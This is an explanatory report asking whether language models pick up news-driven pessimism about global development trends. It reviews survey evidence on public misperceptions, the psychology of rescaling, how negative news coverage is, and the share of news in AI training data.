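# Do Language Models Inherit News-Driven Pessimism About Global Trends?

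## What would it mean for a language model to be pessimistic about the world?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by training on enormous collections of text, including news. People in rich countries tend to think that poverty, child mortality and similar problems are worse than the statistics show. This pattern is best known from surveys by Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tests public knowledge of global development. Many writers blame the news. If they are right, a model trained on the same news might have picked up the same errors.

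One way to check for pessimism is to ask a model what share of the world's population lives in extreme poverty. The World Bank (2026) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 a day, after adjusting for what money buys in different countries. It puts the share at 10.1% for 2024, about 824 million people, and projects 9.8% for 2026. So "about 10%" is correct. "About 30%" is a pessimistic error, meaning an estimate that makes the world look worse than the data show, and "about 3%" is an optimistic one. Answers of 9% or 11% shouldn't count as errors, since the Bank itself revised its estimate from 10.4% to 10.1% between March and September 2026, mostly because a new survey lowered the figure for South Asia.

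The question has to name its indicator (a regularly measured statistic whose level and direction anyone can check). In October 2026 a broader United Nations index of "acute" poverty, which includes factors like schooling, clean water and electricity, rose for the first time since its creation in 2010. It now counts 1.2 billion people as poor, 51.5 million more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). If a question asked only about "poverty" and a model answered "1.2 billion people, and rising", the answer would be right for the UN index but wrong for the World Bank's measure.

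The answer matters because people already take such questions to chatbots. DW, the German broadcaster, cites a Reuters Institute finding that 7% of online news consumers got news from chatbots in 2025. A popular model that gets a number wrong can mislead far more people than a misinformed newspaper reader, because it repeats the error to everyone who asks, including people who write forecasts and policy.

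### Level, direction and forecast

A language model can be pessimistic about the current level of poverty, about how poverty has changed, or about how it will change next. People often conflate these, but it is possible to be right about the level and badly wrong about the direction.

Gapminder (2021) tests beliefs about the level of extreme poverty with a multiple-choice question. It gives the 1980 share as roughly 40% of the world, asks for today's share, and offers 10%, 30% or 50%. Both wrong options are too high, so nobody can make an optimistic error, and a person who picks at random will look pessimistic two times out of three. An open question that takes any number is more informative.

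To test the direction of the trend, Gapminder (2022) asks whether the share of people in extreme poverty has more than halved, stayed about the same or almost doubled over the last 20 years. It has more than halved, from 28% in 2005 to 10% in 2025. The choice of period matters a lot, though. In 1950, around 60% of humanity was extremely poor, according to Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026), although the early figures involve a good deal of extrapolation because few countries ran surveys. Since 2015, the share has fallen by only three percentage points, according to the United Nations' *No poverty* (2026). Mahler also reports that more than half of the world's extremely poor people live in countries where extreme poverty has increased over the past ten years. A model would therefore be right to answer that most poor people live in countries where poverty is rising, but wrong to answer that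 poverty is rising in the world as a whole.

Gapminder's *The Negativity Instinct* advises readers to practise distinguishing a level ("bad") from a direction of change ("better"), because things can be both bad and better at once. For example, 800 million people living in extreme poverty is bad, but much better than the 2.3 billion in 1990.

The word "pessimistic" is hardest to apply to forecasts, because past trends and expert projections can differ. Gapminder's figures show that the share of people in extreme poverty fell 18 points in 20 years, and a straight line through them reaches zero in about 2036. The institutions that compile the data do not expect this. The United Nations projects about 9% for 2030, and Mahler calculates that if every country continues on its current path, the share will climb to around 15% by 2050, or more than 600 million additional people. The countries that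 drove the long decline have few extremely poor people left. Many of the world's remaining extremely poor people live in places that have made little progress for a decade, and populations in the poorer countries are growing by nearly 2.5% a year, against 0.5% elsewhere. The global total can therefore rise even while the rate in every country falls.

These projections also change. In Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025), Max Roser projected that the number of extremely poor people would fall from 831 million in 2025 to 793 million in 2030 and rise only after that. A year later, the World Bank's flagship report, summarised on its *Poverty* page, projects a higher number in 2030 than today unless growth per person picks up. In a hopeful scenario from the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*, the share of people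 in extreme poverty would fall to 1.2% by 2050 if all countries matched South Korea's historical pace. Roser warns that "these projections are not predictions". They describe where current trends lead, and countries have broken out of stagnation before.

A model that predicts extreme poverty will rise by mid-century matches the World Bank's projection from current trends. One that predicts it will vanish by 2036 may extrapolate too far from past progress. It is too early to call either forecast wrong, and neither shows whether the model's estimate of current poverty is right. Judging a model's forecasts requires questions whose outcomes have since become known, or at least other forecasters' predictions for comparison.

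### Where a model's answer comes from

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next word in a very large amount of text. If a sentence such as "one in ten people live in extreme poverty" appears many times in that text, the model gets better at predicting how such sentences end. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, ratings from humans or other AI systems, and other rewards, such as credit for correctly solving a maths problem. In practice, a model's "belief" about poverty means the answer it gives consistently across different wordings of the question.

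A model has seen little or no text from after its training cut-off, so unless it can search the web, its information about the world stops around that date. DW found an assistant naming Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took over, which looks like a mistake caused by the cut-off. Statistics go out of date in the same way. *WorldBench* (Moayeri et al., 2024) tests models on World Bank figures for individual countries, partly to find out when their stored facts begin to go out of date.

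A fair question about extreme poverty gives the year and the poverty line, because outdated data can make a model look either too pessimistic or too optimistic. Extreme poverty has fallen for decades, so old figures are usually higher, and a model that answers 28% may just be reproducing the figure for 2005. (Gapminder suspects that many people similarly rely on what they learned at school.) But the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 a day to $3.00 in June 2025. A model with an earlier cut-off will have been trained mostly on figures for the lower line, which counts fewer people as poor, so its answer may look slightly too optimistic for that reason alone.

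### The suspicion as a chain of four claims

Gapminder says that "relentless negativity in the news" reinforces people's old stereotypes and their false belief that progress is not happening. Its *Artificial Worldview Benchmark* extends this concern to chatbots by asking them factual questions that people generally get wrong. The argument that negative news makes a model wrong about poverty depends on four claims, each of which could be false.

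1. News over-reports bad events, compared with how often they happen. Slow improvement makes poor copy. By Roser's arithmetic about 115,000 people left extreme poverty on an average day over the last 35 years, and hardly any of those days differed enough from the day before to make a story. The claim could still be false for a particular indicator, since some improvements do get coverage. Nor does a gloomy article have to mislead: the report on the UN's poverty index was bad news with a number in it.

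2. Models train on a lot of news. Developers also use encyclopedias, textbooks, scientific papers, official reports, computer code and a great many ordinary web pages, and they filter and weight the mixture. News could turn out to be a thin slice of the whole.

3. The news shapes the model's answers about an indicator more than the statistics do. For something as well documented as extreme poverty this looks like the weakest link. A person who reads about a famine and later has to guess the global poverty rate will probably reason from the famine, because no figure comes to mind. A model has trained on the famine story too, but the story contains no sentence about the global rate, whereas thousands of other documents do, and pretraining rewards the model for reproducing how those sentences end. The claim is more plausible for indicators that few people write about. There the model may have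 little to go on except the general drift of the coverage.

4. Post-training leaves the result in place. It might correct the number, if raters reward accuracy. It might also overshoot, since developers tend to want a friendly and encouraging assistant, or add a gloom of its own by rewarding warnings and caveats.

The suspicion holds only if all four claims are true. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 24%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why "news is negative and models train on news" is a much weaker argument than it sounds.

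A model's answers, at the end of the chain, are easier to test than the links before them, but they don't show what happened at each link. If a model gives the correct poverty rate, the chain has broken somewhere, at least for that indicator, but the answer doesn't show where. If the model gives 30%, the news is one possible cause, but old documents or post-training could produce the same answer. To show that the news is responsible, a researcher would have to change the amount or kind of news a model is trained on and see whether its answers change.

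### Gloomy words and wrong numbers

The United Nations opens its 2026 summary on poverty by saying that progress "has stalled", while the World Bank opens its October post on the same subject with "remarkable progress". Both put the current share of people in poverty at 10%. They differ in tone and in the period they emphasise, and a model could write either text without getting anything wrong.

A cheerful sentence can contain a pessimistic error too. "Wonderful news: only a quarter of humanity still lives in extreme poverty" overstates poverty, but software that scores text for positive and negative wording would rate it as optimistic. Evidence about a model's tone therefore cannot establish whether its numbers are wrong. Tone may deserve attention in its own right. A model that answers "how is the world doing?" with only true and dismal facts will leave the reader with a poor picture of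 the world, but the problem there is which facts it selects, and that needs a different test.

Wrong estimates are evidence of pessimism only if they lean consistently toward the gloomy side. Suppose two models each estimate five percentages, on topics such as poverty and child deaths, and we record each error in percentage points, as positive if the estimate is too gloomy and negative if it is too rosy. (For something good, such as vaccination, an estimate that is too low counts as positive.) Model A's errors are +12, −9, +3, −8 and +2, and Model B's are +7, +6, +8, +5 and +8. Both miss by 6.8 points on average. Model A's errors go in both directions and sum to zero, as we would expect from ignorance, while Model B's are all too gloomy, which indicates a misperception. Distinguishing the two requires signed errors, which record direction as well as size.

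Gapminder makes the same distinction for people by comparing them with chimpanzees that pick answers at random. On twelve questions with three options each, a chimpanzee would average four correct answers, and a person who knows nothing about the subject should do about as well. People who reliably score below four must hold false beliefs that lead them away from the right answers.

Applying this to models requires some care. A thousand survey respondents give more or less separate answers, so a shared lean among them is striking. If a single model answers "30%" a thousand times, that shows only that it has one fixed wrong figure for one indicator. Five or ten wrong figures that were all too pessimistic would be more interesting, especially if models from different developers shared them, although those models trained on overlapping text and so are not fully independent. The model's confidence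 in its figure also matters. Political scientists often reserve "misperception" for false beliefs that people hold with confidence, and a model that answers 30% but rates 10% as nearly as likely is closer to not knowing than to being misinformed.

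## How wrong are people about global trends, and why?

The best-known evidence that people share a gloomy picture of the world comes from Gapminder's *Misconception Study 2017*. The polling companies Novus and Ipsos MORI put twelve three-option questions to about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries, including Norway, Hungary, Japan and the United States. The respondents came from online panels, which the companies weighted to match each country's population. On average, people got 2.2 questions right, whereas random guessing would average four. Only 10% got more than four right, compared with about 37% expected from random guessing, and 15% got all twelve wrong, compared with less than 1%.

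One of the questions was how many girls in low-income countries finish primary school: 20%, 40% or 60%. Only 7% of people chose the correct answer, 60%, according to Gapminder's *Fact Question 1*. Another, reprinted in Current Affairs' *Why 'Factfulness' Cannot Save Us* (2021), was whether yearly deaths from natural disasters had more than doubled, stayed about the same or fallen to less than half over the last hundred years. They have fallen to less than half. A third was how many years of school 30-year-old women worldwide have had, given that men of that age have had ten. The answer is nine. In the twelve countries that Ipsos MORI covered, 22% of people chose nine, 52% chose six and 26% chose three, according to Ipsos' *Mind the gap* (2018).

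People did better than chance on some questions. Gapminder reports that 37% correctly chose 70 years for world life expectancy over 50 or 60, slightly more than would by guessing at random. Gapminder left a thirteenth question, about whether climate experts expect the world to get warmer, out of the scores because 87% of people got it right. Including it would raise the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still well below the 4.3 expected from random guessing.

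Later surveys produced similar results. Gapminder's *Global Misconception Study 2019* covered 15,500 people in 31 countries. Gapminder's *Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* put 18 questions about the UN's development goals to about a thousand people in four Nordic countries and a small British sample. They averaged 3.2 correct answers, while random choice would average 6. In June 2023 Gapminder asked people in seven countries about refugees. According to Gapminder's *Misconception Studies*, those who wanted more refugees in their country and those who wanted fewer were equally wrong, so the errors don't seem to come from hostility to refugees.

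The errors can also shrink. Gapminder (2017) reported that the share of Swedes who correctly answered a question on child vaccination had risen to 27%, from 8% in an earlier survey, and that Swedes had for the first time done better than random guessing on whether global poverty was rising or falling.

### Questions chosen because people fail them

People can score below chance by choosing the middle option when unsure, as well as by holding the false beliefs that Gapminder infers from the low scores. In the 2020 test, 16 of the 18 questions listed their options in order, such as 20%, 40% and 60%, and the right answer was always at one end. Someone who chose the middle option every time would have scored two out of 18, worse than the average respondent, without believing anything in particular about the world. The three 2017 questions quoted above have the same layout, and half of the respondents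 picked the middle option on women's schooling.

This kind of caution can't be the whole explanation. Almost half of the British respondents in 2020 chose the most extreme option available, that more than 66% of the world's plastic waste ends up in the oceans. The true figure is below 6%. Still, a score of 2.2 is weaker evidence of false beliefs than the comparison with random choice suggests.

Critics also object to how Gapminder chooses its questions. Hans Rosling, the Swedish physician who co-founded Gapminder, used the 2017 test to open *Factfulness*, which he wrote with Ola Rosling and Anna Rosling Rönnlund. In a review, Frank Götmark complains that the correct answers are meant to show how much better the world is. The Overpopulation Project's *Can the book “Factfulness” be improved?* proposes some questions with grim answers. One is how far the share of fish stocks that are overexploited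 or have collapsed has risen since 1950, when it was about 1%. Another is how many of the world's poorest people together own as much as the richest 42 people; the answer is half of humanity. Guessing too low on either is an optimistic error, so a test full of such questions might make the same public look complacent.

With about a thousand respondents in a country, random guessing would put the share of correct answers within a few points of 33%, so the 7% on girls' schooling is too low to be a chance result that Gapminder happened to pick out. But the choice of questions does undermine the average score of 2.2. If an organisation looks for facts that people get wrong and drops a question because people get it right, the average depends partly on that selection and doesn't measure how much people know about the world in general.

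Gapminder has a reasonable case for working this way. It says it aims to build lists of facts that people "consistently get wrong", because people don't look up what they think they already know. A teacher's list of the words pupils most often misspell is useful in the same way, even though marks on it are a poor measure of how well the pupils spell. Gapminder also describes the 2020 report as "not an academic study". But a list of selected errors can't support a broader conclusion like Gapminder's 2019 headline, "People are systematically wrong about the world!"

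### Errors that were not pessimistic

The 2020 test contains some evidence that people are not pessimistic about everything. On eleven of its 18 questions, including those on hunger, suicide and drinking water, every wrong option makes the world look worse than it is. Five more are about things that are not obviously good or bad, such as how much of the world economy comes from farming, forestry and fishing. On the other two, people can be too optimistic. Fossil fuels supply about 81% of the world's energy, but in all five countries a majority chose 61% or 41%. Many people also underestimated how much of the excess heat from global warming the oceans absorb.

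The polling company Ipsos asks people about their own countries and often lets them name any percentage, which avoids the problem of the middle option. For *Perils of Perception* (2025), it interviewed 22,989 adults in 30 countries in autumn 2024. On average, they guessed that immigrants make up 24% of their country's population, when the true average is 11%. Whether that error is pessimistic depends on what a person thinks of immigration. Guesses about the richest 1%'s share of household wealth are easier to classify, at least for people who dislike inequality. The British guessed 53% (the true figure is 21%) and Americans 60% (35%), so both thought their countries were more unequal than they are. Indians guessed 16% when the true figure is 33%, and people in Mexico, Thailand, Chile and South Africa also guessed too low.

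Ipsos' *Is Life Getting Better?* (2025) reports a survey of 23,772 adults in 30 countries, conducted in August and September 2025. On average, respondents put the world's adult literacy rate at 73%, well below the true 88%, and the average guess was too low in every country surveyed. Respondents also underestimated the rate for 1975, guessing 56% when it was 65%. People who simply believed that the world was in decline would have guessed higher for 1975.

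### Rescaling, a rival to the news

Gapminder usually blames the news for such errors, though it also writes that it doesn't know exactly where they come from. It suggests that people overestimate the number of refugees because refugees are always in the news, and that they underestimate fossil fuel use because of "all the talk about new and clean technologies". These explanations are plausible, but Gapminder proposed them after seeing the answers, and media coverage could explain either an overestimate or an underestimate. When Ipsos asked its 2024 respondents why people get such facts wrong, 45% blamed social media, 42% blamed the media, and only 19% said that people are bad with numbers.

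The 19% may be partly right. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, point out that people overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones whatever the subject. They do so even where news coverage plays no part, such as when judging what share of the dots on a screen are a certain colour or how many letters in a string are A's.

Psychologists call the habit of shifting an uncertain estimate toward a typical value rescaling, and it can be rational. Suppose the first three trees you see of a new species are exceptionally tall. A reasonable guess is that the species is tall, but probably not as tall as those three, because most trees are shorter and three is a small sample. Estimating percentages works the same way. An American who has hardly ever met a Cambodian American has some evidence that the group is tiny, but also knows that most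 groups people ask about are larger, and so settles on a figure in between. The true share is about 0.07%, so almost any compromise will be too high.

Landy and colleagues turn this into a formula:

log-odds(estimate) = g × log-odds(truth) + (1 − g) × log-odds(prior)

The log-odds of a proportion p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The formula uses this scale because people seem to process proportions as odds, so the step from 6% to 20% feels about as large as the step from 20% to 50%. The prior is the figure a person would expect for a typical proportion before knowing anything about this one. The weight g runs from 0, where the person ignores the evidence and gives the prior, to 1, where the person reports the truth. The formula describes someone whose information is accurate, so any error it produces comes only from rescaling.

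As an illustration, if g = 0.5 and the prior is 50%, which has log-odds of zero, the estimate has half the log-odds of the true rate. Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds. If the true poverty rate is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, the square root is 1 to 3, and the estimate is 25%. If the true vaccination rate is 88%, the odds are about 7.3 to 1, the square root is about 2.7 to 1, and the estimate is 73%. Someone who gave these two answers would overestimate poverty and underestimate vaccination, and would look like a pessimist even if they had never read the news.

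When a bad condition affects 80% of people, rescaling turns the odds of 4 to 1 into 2 to 1, or 67%, and the same person looks like an optimist. Rescaling therefore makes people too pessimistic about rare problems and common benefits, and too optimistic about common problems and rare benefits. Tests of knowledge about global development mostly cover rare problems and common benefits, since extreme poverty and hunger now affect a minority of the world's people while schools and vaccines reach most children. Rescaling also fits the error about fossil fuels, because it turns a true share of 81% into 67%, which is closer to the wrong option of 61% than to the right one.

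To test the idea, Landy and colleagues reanalysed two large surveys. In the 2014 edition of *Perils of Perception*, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated figures such as the share of Muslims, Christians and unemployed people in their country. Of the 98 average national estimates, 95 were too high for small groups or too low for large ones. Allowing for rescaling cut the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6. In the second, a European survey, 38,339 people estimated how many of their country's residents were born abroad, and the same adjustment cut the error from 9 points to 5.

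The immigration result is the hardest to reconcile with blaming the media. People in all 14 countries of the Ipsos survey overestimated the number of immigrants, sometimes by a factor of eight. Yet in most of those countries, their guesses were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. If news or fear were inflating the guesses, they should have been higher than the formula predicts. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) later made the same case in *Quirks of cognition* about Americans' large overestimates of the size of minority groups such as Muslims and Latinos.

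Landy and colleagues chose the values of g and the prior to fit the survey answers, so part of the improvement comes from the fitting. A good fit also doesn't prove that people know the truth and hedge, because a similar pattern would appear if some people knew roughly the right figure and the rest guessed "half". Landy and colleagues allow that the news may explain the errors that remain after rescaling, but they criticize researchers for trying to explain the whole error.

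### Where rescaling fails

The same illustrative values, g = 0.5 and a prior of 50%, fit some recent survey averages closely and others not at all.

| Quantity | Truth | Estimate with rescaling | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigrants, 30-country average | 11% | 26% | 24% |
| World adult literacy, 2025 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| World adult literacy, 1975 | 65% | 58% | 56% |
| Wealth of the richest 1%, Great Britain | 21% | 34% | 53% |
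| Wealth of the richest 1%, India | 33% | 41% | 16% |
| American support for a carbon tax | 67% | 59% | 37% |

A pull toward 50% can bring an estimate close to 50% but never past it. The British guess about wealth overshoots, and the Indian one moves away from 50% altogether. Gapminder's question on girls' schooling raises the same difficulty. Rescaling turns a true 60% into 55%, and even the strongest pull stops at 50%, which is no closer to the wrong option of 40% than to the right one. Yet 93% of people chose 40% or 20%. (The options themselves may have influenced them, since the middle of the range on offer was 40%.)

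The carbon tax figures come from a survey of American opinion. The formula could fit them with a different prior, but with g at 0.5 that prior would have to be about 15%, and it's hard to see why people would expect a typical policy to be that unpopular. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to explain the figures by simulating social networks in which people judge public opinion from those around them. Even with rescaling and inaccurate priors added, the simulations reproduced the real error only if opponents of the tax kept to themselves far more than supporters did. When the simulations also included media that over-represent opponents, more ordinary networks could produce the same error. Slanted coverage could therefore explain the error, but the evidence that American coverage of climate policy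 is slanted this way is mixed.

The biggest problem for rescaling is that it doesn't easily explain why people get the direction of a trend wrong. With the values above, it turns the fall in extreme poverty from 28% in 2005 to 10% in 2025 into a smaller fall, from 38% to 25%. If a person treats both years alike, the larger true figure always gives the larger estimate. The order could flip if the person knew the old figure much better than the new one. With a prior of 50%, they would have to give the evidence about 2025 less than half the weight they give the evidence about 2005. Otherwise rescaling might lead someone to answer that poverty "stayed about the same", but not that it rose.

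Our World in Data's *Most of us are wrong about how the world has changed* (2018) describes an Ipsos MORI survey of 26,489 people in 28 countries. In the survey, 52% believed that the share of people in extreme poverty had increased over the previous 20 years, and only one in five knew that it had fallen. Just 39% knew that child mortality in developing regions had fallen, although it had halved. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the poverty result, because people who were guessing would have chosen "increased" and "decreased" about equally often.

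People also tend to be too pessimistic about crime. In the 2024 Ipsos survey, majorities in 25 of 30 countries thought their country's homicide rate was higher than in 2000. The rate has clearly risen in only one of the 30, Mexico.

In the 28-country survey, people in countries that were poor in 1990 did better on both poverty and child mortality than people in rich countries. Perhaps they had watched conditions improve around them, while people in rich countries knew distant poverty mainly from the news. A universal habit like rescaling wouldn't obviously produce such a gap. But the pattern reverses for life expectancy, which Ipsos asked about in 2025. In nine countries, most of them middle-income ones such as India, Peru and Mexico, people's average guesses for 1975 and 2025 imply that life expectancy in their own country fell, when it rose greatly in all nine. Germans, Swedes and Americans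 got the direction right.

The Mexican answers suggest another source of error besides the news. Mexicans guessed that life expectancy had fallen from 71.8 years in 1975 to 68.5, when it had risen from 61.9 to 75.4. They underestimated the present figure by about seven years and overestimated the 1975 figure by about ten. Bad news might explain the first error, but it is hard to see how today's news could explain the second.

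## How negative is the news, and how much of it do models read?

The suspicion that models inherit pessimism from the news is based on two claims, that news over-reports bad events and that models train on a lot of news. Causes of death are a good test of the first claim because official statistics cover nearly every death and anyone can count the articles. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths in the United States in 2023 with how often the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website mentioned each cause that year. It covers the twelve leading causes of death, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism.

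Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths in this comparison but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. Coverage differed little among the three outlets, despite their different politics.

The figure for terrorism is so large partly because terrorists killed only 16 people in the United States that year, about 0.0007% of the deaths counted. Multiplying that share by 18,000 gives terrorism roughly 12% of the mentions. But the New York Times also reports on attacks abroad, so deaths worldwide may be a fairer comparison. An earlier edition of the analysis, the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019), puts terrorism at 0.06% of global deaths in 2016. Compared with that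 share, terrorism would still be over-represented about 200-fold.

Coverage that favours dramatic deaths over common ones can make the world look better as well as worse. Someone who guessed death rates from the New York Times would be too pessimistic about homicide and too optimistic about heart disease. The stronger reason to think the news makes people pessimistic is that slow improvement rarely makes a story. Our World in Data points out that death rates from cancer and heart disease have fallen dramatically with little media attention. Crime has also fallen a lot since the early 1990s, yet in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before.

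### Violent deaths in 42 million newspaper entries

Casolino (2020), in *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers*, searched the online archives of the New York Times and three Italian newspapers for words such as "killed" and "suicide". The archives hold 42 million entries. Where an article gave a death toll, Casolino recorded it and plotted the number of articles against the number of people killed. The result is close to a power law:

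N(k) = A × k^(−γ)

Here N(k) is the number of articles reporting k deaths, A is a constant, and γ sets how quickly the number of articles falls as the toll rises. For the New York Times, γ is 1.44, so about 28 times as many articles report 20 deaths as report 200.

The newspapers printed only about half as many articles on foreign accidents with two to ten deaths as the curve for larger events predicts. Casolino infers that editors skip half of these smaller events. That assumes small foreign accidents would otherwise follow the same curve as large ones, which nobody has checked against a list of real accidents. Coverage also shifts further toward events with high death tolls as distance grows, about five times as steeply in the Italian papers as in the New York Times. Readers of the Italian papers therefore hear about distant countries disproportionately through large disasters.

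The archives give less support to the idea that news keeps getting grimmer. The share of New York Times articles containing "killed" doubled during the 1960s and then stayed roughly level until 2017. In the Italian papers, the equivalent share has declined in recent decades, while Italians have felt increasingly threatened by violence. Casolino concludes that press coverage can't directly explain the growing fear.

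The wording of news may have changed differently from its subject matter. In 2022 David Rozado and colleagues used language models to label the sentiment of 23 million headlines from 47 American outlets, and found that headlines became more negative between 2000 and 2019. The two results are compatible, since a newspaper can report the same number of killings in angrier language. But automatic labels may overstate negativity. For *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked trained annotators to mark passages likely to bias a reader in 50 news articles on subjects such as COVID-19, migration and the war in Ukraine. According to the final labels, 23 of the articles contained passages that exploit readers' sensitivity to bad news. Six recent language models flagged an average of 39 articles. A model that labels too much text as negative would exaggerate the level of negativity in every year, though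 that wouldn't by itself create a rise over time.

Only six of the 50 articles contained declinism, the suggestion that things used to be better. The sample is small, and the annotators often disagreed about negativity (one marked it in 24 articles, the other in 11). Still, if explicit claims of decline are uncommon even in articles on contentious subjects, most of the gloom in the news must come from which events journalists choose and how they describe them.

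News can also be too positive. Italy's Fascist government told newspapers to ignore suicides and limit crime reports to a few lines. Casolino estimates that *Corriere della Sera* left out about 17,000 articles on suicide during those years, nearly three times as many as it printed.

### What readers click on

One explanation for this selection is that readers want negative news. *Manufacturing Pessimism* summarises research finding that negative, large and unexpected events reliably reach the front page, and that viewers in many countries react more strongly to bad news than to good. The best experimental evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website known for click-bait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed each visitor one at random, and kept the version that drew the most clicks.

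Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and 205 million views. They used a dictionary to count positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%, both in relative terms. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%.

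Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, later reported that Upworthy's server had probably failed to randomise properly between June 2013 and January 2014, which put 22% of the tests in doubt. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

Because chance decided who saw which headline, this is good evidence that negative wording causes clicks. It doesn't show that people prefer stories about bad events, since every comparison was between headlines for the same story. Nor did the preference make Upworthy's headlines gloomy overall. Positive words made up 2.83% of the text and negative words 2.62%, even at a company that chose headlines for their clicks. (The gap is small, and the second most common "positive" word was "pretty", which a dictionary would count as positive even in "pretty awful".)

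Sharing on social media may add to the effect. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* finds that people share negative articles more than others, and argues that this gives journalists a reason to write more of them. The evidence is observational, so something else about these articles, such as their subject, could explain why people share them.

### Does the news make people's estimates worse?

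Most of the evidence here is correlational. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Our World in Data, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. The news might have worried them, but people who live in dangerous places or already worry about crime also have more reason to follow crime news. Worrying about crime is also different from misjudging the crime rate.

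For *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026), Eminente, Olsson and colleagues asked 866 Americans in 2024 to estimate the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country, and compared the answers with census figures. They counted an answer as an overestimate if it exceeded the census figure by more than a tenth of that figure. More than half of white respondents and more than half of respondents of colour overestimated the national share.

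White respondents who thought people of colour appeared often in the news were more likely to overestimate, especially for the whole country. For their own neighbourhood and city, whether they had friends, relatives or colleagues of colour mattered most. This makes sense if people judge nearby places from experience and distant ones from the media. Overestimation was also linked to negative coverage at the national level, but to positive coverage at the local level.

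In both groups in the same survey, people who followed the news several times a day were less likely to overestimate than people who rarely followed it, so more news doesn't simply mean more error. Frequent users of social media were more likely to overestimate. Eminente and colleagues suggest that regular news readers pick up accurate statistics, and cite earlier work in which giving people reliable figures corrected their misperceptions.

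Their survey can't separate cause from effect, as they acknowledge. Respondents gave their own impression of how frequent coverage was, and someone who already believes that a group is large may notice it more often in the news. Better-informed people may also choose to follow the news. Some of the overestimation may come from rescaling, regardless of what people read. Like the guesses about immigration, these errors aren't clearly pessimistic.

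An experiment that changed how much news people read would be more informative, but such experiments are expensive. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) plan one in *Demand for Online News, Inertia, and Misperceptions*. They first tried in September 2024 but stopped before assigning anyone to a group, because recruiting enough participants would have cost too much. For now, the evidence that news misrepresents how often events happen is much stronger than the evidence that it misleads its readers about them.

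### How much of the training text is news?

The largest AI companies don't publish enough to show how much news their models are trained on. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide what to disclose, and usually keep the detailed composition of their data private. Companies that let anyone download their models also rarely disclose what their training sets contain, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which adds that the field is becoming less transparent.

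Researchers can, however, examine public training sets. Most of these start from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to sort the pages in a cleaned sample of Common Crawl into 24 formats. The sample contained 200 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The paper then measured how the mix of formats changed under two filters that developers use to select high-quality text. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM project's filter selects text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

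| Format, as a share of tokens | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Press releases and organisations' news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Essays, editorials, long reads | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
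| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Before filtering, the web text contains more news than encyclopedic and academic text combined. After either filter, it contains about three to four times as much encyclopedic and academic text as news. The news figures leave out editorials and long magazine pieces, which can also be gloomy and make up a larger share of the text after either filter. The sorting is also imperfect. But if commercial developers filter in a similar way, news articles probably make up less than a tenth of the web text they use.

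A different classification gives a somewhat higher share of news, about 14%. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used an English web collection called HPLT, which contains about 404 billion tokens of news. The paper's main categories add up to roughly 2,850 billion tokens. The share is approximate because a page can belong to more than one category. The collection had also been cleaned less than the text in the table.

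Myntti and colleagues then trained small models on one kind of text each and gave them standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model trained only on news was among the weaker ones, scoring below those trained on instructions, descriptions or opinion writing. A model trained on a mixture of all the categories beat every model trained on just one. Developers who choose data by such tests therefore have a reason to use less news, even if they aren't concerned about pessimism.

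News looks more prominent in a list of the biggest websites. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, an early training set built from Common Crawl, and found the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera among its 25 largest sources. Google's collection of patents ranked first, and the top 25 also included Wikipedia and scientific publishers. *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, also found news sites among the largest sources in C4 and two later training sets. Both findings are consistent with a news share of around 9%, because most of the web's text comes from a huge number of small sites, which more often belong to blogs, shops and organisations than to news outlets.

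*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), at the other extreme, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. Newspapers rarely license their articles openly, so the collection's dedicated news source supplies 0.038% of the tokens in the mixture prepared for training. If a model trained on that mixture were as pessimistic about poverty as models trained on ordinary web text, news would be an unlikely cause of the pessimism.

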